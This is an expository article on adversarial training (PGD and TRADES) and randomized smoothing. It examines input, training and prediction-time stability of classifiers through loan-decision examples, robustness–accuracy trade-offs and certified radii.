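# Adversarial training, randomized smoothing and the stability of predictions about individuals

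## Three kinds of prediction stability

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing are two methods for making a machine-learning model's output resist small changes to its input. Researchers developed both to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker alters too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify them. Adversarial training trains the model on such inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the class that the model returns most often. Models of the same general type now also inform decisions about people in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Resistance to small changes looks attractive there for a further reason, since a decision about a person should not depend on accidental factors, but whether the two methods help depends on which accidental factors are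 involved.

A bank's model refuses a woman's application for a car loan. The model might have approved her if her record had been slightly different, with an income a few dollars higher or a job begun a month earlier. The bank might also have got a model that approves her unchanged record if it had trained on a slightly different set of past customers, or repeated the same training with different random numbers. Or the model may draw random numbers each time it answers, so it could refuse her and later approve her on the same record.

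### What a classifier is and where chance enters

A classifier is a function h that takes a record x (a list of numbers such as income, debts and years in a job) and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" or "deny". Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of one class, and approve when the score reaches a threshold, often one half. The records whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) defines confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities, whether or not the top class is correct.

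The bank trains the model h on a training set S, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as predictions depart from the known outcomes. For a neural network, the algorithm starts from random parameter values and goes through the cases in small batches in a random order. Often it also switches off random parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes these random choices.

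Fixing a network's starting values and the order of its training data may not be enough to make its predictions repeatable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached about 92% accuracy each time. When the starting values and data order varied, two runs disagreed on roughly 8% of test images. When both were fixed, the disagreement fell to zero on ordinary processors but stayed at 3.7% on graphics processors, because graphics processors do not carry out arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

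### The three kinds

Input stability concerns one trained model. A prediction for a record x is input-stable within a radius ε if the model returns the same class for every record within distance ε of x, under some chosen measure of distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that for a linear classifier, which approves when w·x + b is positive, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and no shorter change can alter the decision. A neural network's boundary can curve and fold, so there is no similar formula for the distance to it.

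The applicant's prediction is training-stable if, with her record unchanged, it stays the same when the bank retrains the model on slightly different data or with another random seed. Banks routinely retrain models as new data arrive or engineers change the software.

Randomness at prediction time can change a prediction even when the record and the model stay the same. Some designers add it on purpose. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, study equalized odds, a rule that error rates should match across groups such as men and women. They show that a classifier without randomness can satisfy the rule only under restrictive conditions on the data, whereas a randomized one can satisfy it under mild assumptions. But an individual's outcome can then change from run to run. A client refused by a bank has good reason to ask for another run, because if the model approves her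 with probability 20%, ten runs give her an 89% chance of at least one approval. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) makes the same objection on grounds of fairness, since one person may get different treatment on different runs. It also describes a security problem, which is that a randomized classifier that is right 99% of the time on an input will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

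Randomized smoothing involves this third kind of stability indirectly, through the way its predictions are estimated. In principle, the smoothed prediction is fixed: it is the class that the underlying model returns most often when noise is added to the input. No one can compute this exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a finite number of random draws, using a procedure that abstains when the draws leave the most common class in doubt. If a bank stored the draws and reused them, the applicant would get the same answer every time, but that answer would still depend on which draws the bank had stored.

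### Measuring dependence on the training run

The plainest measure of training stability compares two models, h₁ and h₂, over the whole population. Their disagreement, which engineers call churn, is the share of inputs to which they assign different classes:

disagreement(h₁, h₂) = Pr[h₁(X) ≠ h₂(X)], for a randomly drawn record X.

The accuracy of two models limits how often their predictions can disagree, but otherwise gives little information about the rate of disagreement. Two models can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example with a model of 90% accuracy and a successor of 91%. If the successor repeats all the correct answers and fixes a few errors, the two differ on 1% of cases. If they make errors on different people, they differ on 19%.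 Accuracy rises by one percentage point in both cases, so a bank that looks only at accuracy cannot tell them apart.

Disagreement is an average over people, and an applicant wants to know about herself. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, therefore define the variance of a prediction at one record x. Let D and D′ be two training sets of the same size, drawn independently from the same source. Counting a mismatch as 1 and a match as 0,

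var(x) = Pr[h_D(x) ≠ h_D′(x)] = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that a freshly trained model approves x. The variance is 0 when every model gives her the same answer and reaches its maximum of one half when her approval is a coin toss. Averaged over the population, it equals the expected disagreement between two freshly trained models, so the two measures describe the same instability at different scales.

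A bank has only one dataset, so it has to imitate the redrawing, usually with the bootstrap. It draws cases at random from the training set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then trains a model on that set. It does this B times. If B₁ of the models approve the applicant and B₀ refuse her, the estimate of her variance is 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)). Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with 100 simple statistical models (logistic regressions) fitted to COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants for predicting reoffending. All 100 models agreed about one defendant but split over another, so picking one model for use would have decided the second defendant's classification more or less at random.

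Leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) is a stricter test on a much smaller change. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, start from the intuition that a person's loan should not depend on whether some unrelated stranger once applied to the same bank. Write h_S for the model that the learning rule produces from S, and h_S∖i for the model it produces when example i is missing. Then

LUF(h, S, x) = max over i and k of |Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_S∖i(x) = k]|,

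where i runs over the training examples, k over the classes, and the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. With the seed fixed, and the hardware behaving, each probability is 0 or 1, so LUF is 1 if some single removal flips the decision and 0 if none does. Averaging over people gives the expected LUF of a population.

One of Black and Fredrikson's cases illustrates the definition. They used the Adult dataset, which draws on US census records, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. A small neural network predicted with a score of 0.87 that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. They then removed one person from the training data, a 39-year-old man in the service industry who had left school after the 11th grade, and retrained the network with everything else unchanged. The new model predicted that the woman earned $50,000 or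 less, although her original score was not borderline and she had no obvious connection to the man.

A decision can have an LUF of zero and still vary considerably when the bank redraws its whole sample, for example if no single removal can change the decision but five removals together would. LUF can also be zero when a decision depends on the random seed. Suppose an applicant is approved under half of the random seeds, and this proportion stays the same whichever training example is removed. Her LUF is zero, even though retraining with a different seed could change her outcome. A low value on one measure therefore does not show that a prediction is stable in general.

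### Predictive multiplicity

All of these measures look at models that a particular training process returns. A broader notion takes in every model that would have been good enough. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start with a baseline classifier h₀, the most accurate one available, and collect the set G of all classifiers of the same type whose error rate on the training data is at most t higher, for some small tolerance t. The problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if some member of G gives some person a different prediction from h₀. Marx and colleagues measure its extent over n people in two ways:

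ambiguity = (1/n) Σⱼ max over h in G of 1[h(xⱼ) ≠ h₀(xⱼ)]

discrepancy = max over h in G of (1/n) Σⱼ 1[h(xⱼ) ≠ h₀(xⱼ)]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one good model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change by switching to any single good model.

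A small example from the same paper shows how far the two numbers can differ. A hundred people fall into four groups of 25, according to two yes-or-no features, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when one feature is present without the other. No straight line separates the classes, so a linear classifier can get at most three groups right. Four classifiers do this, each misclassifying a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because whichever classifier is used, every person would get a different answer from at least one of the others.

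The figures for real records were less extreme but still large. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it on over 17% of individuals. The choice among such models affected the predictions of 44%. They also proved that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus t. This bound allows more conflict when the baseline is less accurate, and recidivism is hard to predict accurately.

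The number of good models is not a direct measure of training stability. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of chance at a time: the starting values, the order of the data, or dropout. Varying the starting values often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual inputs than the larger groups produced by varying the other two. The data were images, digits, spoken letters and waveforms, so the same pattern cannot be assumed for loan records, but the finding does show that having more good models need not mean more disagreement.

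For the person concerned, multiplicity is chiefly a problem of justification. If an equally good model would have approved a loan applicant, the bank cannot defend refusing her by pointing to its own model's accuracy. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) read the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They argue that strong conflict among comparable models about a person is a sign that none of them is reliable for that person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, which is separate from whether it is correct, so models can all agree on a wrong answer.

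### Neither kind of stability implies the other

Suppose a bank uses a crude learning rule that gives every applicant the majority label in the training set, with ties going to "deny". If the training set has 501 approvals and 500 denials, the resulting model approves everyone. This model has perfect input stability because it ignores its input, and no change to an applicant's record can alter a decision.

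Removing any one of the 501 approvals makes the count 500 to 500. The tie goes to "deny", so the new model denies everyone. This model also ignores its input and is perfectly input-stable, but every applicant's decision has flipped, and LUF equals 1, its maximum, for every person. Variance is equally bad, because approvals win in about half of the bootstrap samples from these 1,001 cases, which makes each applicant's decision nearly a coin toss.

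Conversely, predictions can be stable under changes to training but unstable under small changes to the input. Suppose the bank uses a fixed rule that approves anyone whose annual income, in whole dollars, is an even number. Because the rule is fixed, removing a training example, redrawing the sample or changing the seed changes no decisions, so LUF and variance are both zero. But one extra dollar of income reverses any decision, and the decision boundary is about as jagged as possible.

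No bank would use either rule, and the examples are not evidence about real models. They show that proving one model's prediction holds within some radius of a person's record does not, by itself, limit what the next training run will produce. LUF and individual fairness differ in the same way. Black and Fredrikson describe individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar outputs, as a constraint on models and LUF as a constraint on learning rules.

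Real training procedures might still link stability under small input changes to stability under retraining. If a prediction sits far from the decision boundary, a modest shift of the boundary after retraining should not change it, and robust methods are supposed to push boundaries away from people's records. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) rely on a similar connection in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. To judge whether a prediction would stay the same under a fresh draw of models, they combine the average model's distance from the threshold with a penalty for how much predictions move under small changes to the input. They add the penalty because models can agree about a record while their boundaries lie arbitrarily close to it. But training hard for input stability might instead make the boundary more sensitive to individual training examples,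 so that it moves further each time the data change. It is therefore an empirical question whether adversarial training or randomized smoothing, when it makes a model's answer about a person resist small changes to her record, also makes that answer depend less on who else was in the training data and which seed the bank used.

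## How PGD adversarial training and TRADES work

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss on the training records as they stand, while adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each record. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as one optimization problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

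Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, y for the true class of record x, and E for the average over cases. S is the set of allowed changes δ, usually all those that move no feature by more than the perturbation radius ε. This limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, which is the largest amount by which δ moves any one feature. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack.

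### The attack on a linear model

The inner problem has an exact solution when the model is linear. Suppose a bank rescales two features of each applicant, gives them weights 2 and −1, and approves when the weighted sum is positive. An applicant with record (1, 1) has a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The most damaging change within radius ε reduces her first feature by ε and raises her second by ε, which lowers her score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.3, her record becomes (0.7, 1.3) and her score 0.1, so she still gets the loan. At ε = 0.4, her record becomes (0.6, 1.4) and her score −0.2, so the bank refuses her.

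Her decision therefore flips at a radius of one third, which is her score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The straight-line distance from her record to the boundary is about 0.45, because a move that changes both features is longer than the change in either feature alone, so a radius is only meaningful if the norm is stated.

### The PGD loop

Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst input by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the record raises the loss fastest. For each training record, the method works as follows.

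1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the record.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, keep only its sign for each feature, and move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a set number of times.
5. Compute the loss at the final point, using the record's true class, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

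In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round of the search computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

For the same applicant, the search uses ε = 0.3, α = 0.1, "approve" as the true class and a random start at (1.05, 0.9). The first three steps move the point to (0.95, 1.0), (0.85, 1.1) and (0.75, 1.2). The fourth step reaches (0.65, 1.3), and the projection returns the first feature to 0.7. The search then stays at (0.7, 1.3), the exact worst case found above.

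Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the loss is logistic, which is log(1 + e^−score) for an applicant who should be approved. One adversarial update at her altered record, (0.7, 1.3), changes the weights to about (2.33, −0.38) and raises the radius at which her decision flips from 0.33 to 0.72. An ordinary training step at her unaltered record gives weights of about (2.27, −0.73) and a flip radius of 0.51. The adversarial update raises the radius more partly because the loss is higher at the altered record, which makes the step longer. It also reduces the total size of the weights from 3 to 2.7, while the ordinary update leaves it at 3. When the weights are smaller relative to the score, an attacker has to change the record more to flip the decision.

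In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD can stop where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest within the allowed radius. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses, so the researchers argued that other attacks relying on gradients would rarely do much better. Networks trained at large radii on a simpler attack, which takes one large step, learned to resist the narrow set of altered images it produces but showed no resistance to PGD.

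They also found that robustness needs a larger network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every input to the same class, even though the same networks learned to classify accurately with ordinary training. A network that always predicts the same class has perfect input stability but is useless, like the majority rule in the previous section.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used ε = 8, on a colour scale of 0 to 255, and seven steps of size 2. Its large network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% under ordinary training, and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. These results are now of historical interest, but 8/255 remains the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

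### TRADES and the two sources of robust error

PGD training puts all the weight on altered inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted explicit control over how much ordinary accuracy a model gives up. They began by splitting its robust error, the share of records for which some input within ε gets the wrong class. Either the model already misclassifies the record as it stands, or it classifies the record correctly but misclassifies something within ε of it. No record can fall under both descriptions, so

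robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of all records that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. If the applicant above would repay her loan, she counts towards neither error at ε = 0.3 but towards boundary error at ε = 0.4.

A count of errors makes a bad training loss, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and the gradient is then zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both counts with smooth quantities that are at least as large. Write f(x) for the score, and code the true class y as +1 for "approve" and −1 for "deny". The product f(x)·y is negative when the decision is wrong, and f(x)·f(x′) is negative when records x and x′ get different decisions. Let φ be a decreasing function that equals at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or less, such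 as a suitably scaled logistic loss. Then the average of φ(f(x)·y) cannot be smaller than the natural error, and a similar average over the worst neighbour x′ cannot be smaller than the boundary error. Adding the two gives the TRADES objective:

min over f of E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ within ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

For problems with more than two classes, the version in common use is

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of D(f(x), f(x′)) ],

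where L is the ordinary loss, f(x) is now the model's list of class probabilities, and β = 1/λ is the weight on the penalty D. As *THAT* (2021) notes, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they match.

The TRADES training loop closely resembles PGD's. The search also takes signed gradient steps and projects back into the allowed region, but it looks for the neighbour whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the original record. It starts from a tiny random displacement because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the record itself, so a search starting there would not move. The weight update then reduces the sum of the ordinary loss on the original record and β times the difference the search found.

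Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used a radius of 0.031 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

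On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 nearly doubled robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. On the easier digit dataset, clean accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point.

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the two aims conflict completely. They divide a line into strips of width ε, and the correct class alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point has a neighbour of the other class within ε. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The TRADES solution approaches the striped classifier as β approaches zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit. The striped classifier resembles the rule in the previous section that approved even-numbered incomes.

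### How the TRADES penalty differs from PGD's loss

The loss in PGD adversarial training compares the model's prediction on the altered record with the true class, while the TRADES penalty compares it with the model's prediction on the original record, even when that prediction is wrong.

PGD adversarial training and TRADES differ most clearly when the model misclassifies someone. Suppose the applicant with a score of 1 would in fact default, so the correct class is "deny". At ε = 0.3, PGD finds the neighbour with the highest score, which is (1.3, 0.7) with a score of 1.9, and training lowers that score. The TRADES search doesn't use her true class. It finds (0.7, 1.3), with a score of 0.1, because that neighbour's predicted probability of approval differs most from hers. The TRADES penalty then draws the two predictions together, while only the ordinary-loss term corrects the mistake.

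Input stability does not require the predicted class to be correct, so the TRADES penalty matches it more closely. Robust accuracy requires a prediction to be both stable and correct, so it counts a stable but wrong prediction about a person as a failure.

The TRADES penalty doesn't need the true class, so TRADES can also use unlabelled records, which Zhang and colleagues pointed to as a way of adding data. Both methods need several extra gradient calculations for each weight update, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

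### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some kinds of data, no amount of data or better training can prevent the loss of clean accuracy. In their example, the class y is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each equals y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. If η is at least 3/√d, the average alone predicts the class with over 99% accuracy, so an accurate classifier will rely on it.

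An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can turn every weak feature's average from +η into −η. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, although no single one has moved much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · δ

against any attacker with a radius of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered records is at most 19% accurate under attack.

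On unaltered records, the strong feature points the wrong way in 5% of cases, while the weak features together point the right way. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must follow the weak features at least four times in five when the two conflict. If an attacker reverses the weak features for everyone, they conflict with the strong feature in 95% of cases, and the strong feature is now right. These inputs look the same to the classifier as the earlier conflicts, so it still follows the weak features and is right at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time. Making some of its 1% of errors on other cases would not raise this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and adversarial training of a linear model in this setting produces that classifier.

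In this account, clean accuracy falls because the model gives up useful but fragile evidence. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the models it analyses, in which the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would vanish without them. Credit records plausibly contain such features, since lenders combine many weak indicators, but no theorem establishes how much of a real model's accuracy depends on them.

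How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST, because the altered images served as extra training examples. With more data, this gain disappeared and then became a loss.

### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off on standard image collections comes from flaws in current training methods. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. The other three collections they checked also had separations well above twice the attack radius, apart from a handful of duplicated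 or very noisy images.

If every two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. For two classes, define

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r

and predict the positive class when f(x) is positive. At a positive example the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to the other class is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving the example by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and f by less than 1, so the sign cannot change. Yang and colleagues point out that the data in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem lack this separation, because the random noise in the weak features has no limit and the classes overlap.

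The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to learn it from a sample, because it assumes that we already know where each class lies. Real training methods fell far short of it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under attack, it correctly classified about 93% of training images and 44% of test images. Part of this gap may come from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training data but falls on new data. Adding dropout to TRADES with β = 6 raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that poor generalization was part of the problem.

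For decisions about people, the disagreement depends on whether the classes are separated, and often they cannot be. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults because of an illness or job loss that the records leave out. Then the distance between the classes is zero, and the existence proof does not apply at any radius. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, and they named identifying criminal activity as a task that needs a much broader notion of robustness.

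### The size of the trade-off now

Since 2017, researchers have considerably reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, largely by using bigger networks and more training images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its leading entry for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which combines the TRADES loss at β = 5 with a ten-step PGD search. The network also trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

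More recent work has improved smaller networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from adversarial training on images generated by a diffusion model, which gives 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. When the network also learns from the diffusion model's internal representations of images, these rise to 93.17% and 67.86%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports gains in both kinds of accuracy over the adversarial training methods it builds on. A better method can therefore raise both, but robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

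In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the remaining gap for all 186 robust models in RobustBench, the newest from 2024. He compared each model's clean accuracy with published figures for ordinary models of the same architecture, or a similar one where no exact figure existed. In the table, ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance.

| Benchmark and radius | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only |
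|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

These averages include old and weak models, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. The ordinary models came from other papers with other training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at that radius had extra data, so the comparison is not controlled.

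The loss of accuracy is much larger when there are more classes to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading RobustBench entry reaches 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, even with 50 million synthetic images. These averages don't show whom the errors affect, and the losses can be uneven across classes and groups.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a stronger attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. MeanSparse, a method that modifies the leading CIFAR-10 network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Another attack lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Similarly, if PGD finds no nearby record that changes the decision about an individual, one may still exist.

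### Choosing a radius for images and for records

For images, researchers choose a radius small enough that a person would see no change and would give the altered picture the same label. All pixels use the same scale, so one limit can apply to all of them. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Below that level, researchers can also compare the radius with distances between classes, like those Yang and colleagues measured, to check that it does not group pictures of different things together.

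The features in a table of records about people lack this common scale. *CaFA* (2025), an attack for tabular data, multiplies the radius ε by the range Rᵢ of each feature, so that feature i may change by at most ε·Rᵢ. Suppose incomes in a bank's data run from $0 to $200,000 and the number of existing loans from 0 to 10. At ε = 0.01, an income may change by $2,000, but the number of loans may change by only 0.1, so it can't change at all because it must be a whole number. To let an applicant have one loan more or fewer, the bank must raise ε to 0.1, which lets incomes change by $20,000. A single extreme value can also change a feature's range. If the bank adds one customer with an income of $2 million, the allowed change in everyone's income becomes ten times larger at the same ε.

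Categories make the mismatch worse. Neural networks usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single one, called one-hot encoding, so changing "renter" to "owner" alters two entries by 1 each, a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.4. A radius of 0.3 therefore rules out every change of category, while a radius of 1.5 permits the change but also lets a standardized income move by 1.5 standard deviations. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) likewise notes that a single norm either restricts categories severely or allows disproportionately large changes.

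An attack that ignores the encoding can also produce impossible records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an image attack to records in which a US state should be encoded as zeros and a single one. Some altered entries reached 247,739. A version of the attack constrained to valid categories produced possible records and took little extra time. Training on impossible records would use some of a model's capacity on cases that no applicant could present, and might reduce its accuracy.

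Whether a record is valid can depend on several fields together. For example, "never employed" and ten years in the current job are each allowed, but not in the same record. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains how the CaFA attack handles such constraints. CaFA first runs a version of PGD adapted to each feature's type and permitted values. It then checks the result against rules inferred from the data, using a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together. If the record breaks a rule, CaFA lets selected features change again until the record satisfies every rule. It is also designed to alter as few features as possible, on the assumption that each alteration requires effort from the attacker.

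Researchers must also decide which features an attack may change. According to *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), a tabular attack should respect features that cannot change, the cost of a change, valid categories and relations between fields. The paper's own experiments use a simpler attack that always alters the same set of features and, as the paper acknowledges, does not model which changes a person could really make. Holding age fixed makes sense against an applicant who tries to deceive the bank, since she cannot become younger, but age should be allowed to vary if the concern is that a clerk might mistype a date of birth.

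The purpose of the radius therefore matters more for records than for images. A radius meant to cover accidental differences could be a few dollars of income or a month in a job, and a bank might estimate it from how often its records contain errors of that size. A much larger change in income may properly change the decision, because it changes the applicant's ability to repay, and a model trained to ignore it would lose accuracy by discarding relevant information. Individual fairness has the same difficulty, since someone must first decide which people count as similar.

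Using published values still requires that judgement. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that predict from a set of labelled example records supplied with each query, with loan approval as an example. It uses a radius of 0.5 for attacks and 0.3 for defences, following the convention that the attack radius should be at least as large as the defence radius. Whether 0.3 is a trivial or an enormous change to a person's record depends on how each feature was scaled and which features could move, so a claim that a tabular model is robust at that radius means little without those details.

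## How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can prove that no record within a certain distance of an applicant's would change the decision. PGD can't prove this, because it can fail to find such a record even when one exists. To get the proof, a bank must run the model on many noisy copies of the applicant's record and decide by a vote over the results, instead of using the model's output for the record itself.

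### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The method starts from any trained classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For a record x,

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + noise) = c]

Each feature receives its own Gaussian noise, drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the bank has standardized incomes and σ = 0.5, about two thirds of the noisy copies have an income within half a standard deviation of the applicant's own. In effect, g approves her if f would approve most of these hypothetical applicants.

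Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every record whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If f approves 90% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 and refuses 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

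The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so it covers a decision tree as well as a network of any size.

### The idea of the proof

The noisy copies of the applicant's record form a cloud centred on x. If her record changes by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. We know that f approves 90% of the original cloud, but not where the refused 10% lies. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the base classifier that approves 90% of the original cloud and as little of the moved cloud as possible.

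Such a classifier should refuse the records whose probability the move increases by the largest factor, which are those furthest in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which approves everything on the near side and refuses everything beyond. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, guarantees that no other classifier does worse.

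For 90% of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from x. Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to the boundary by the length of δ, so the share that f approves is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the approval share at 61% or more, so g still approves her. After a change of length 0.7, the share could be as low as 45%. The lowest possible share reaches one half at a length of 0.64, which is the certified radius.

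The vote shares alone can't certify a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier with those shares would change its answer just beyond this one. Real networks are usually less fragile. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 with a search similar to PGD. For images it had classified correctly with a certified radius R, they found a change that altered the prediction within 1.5R in 17% of cases and within 2R in 53%.

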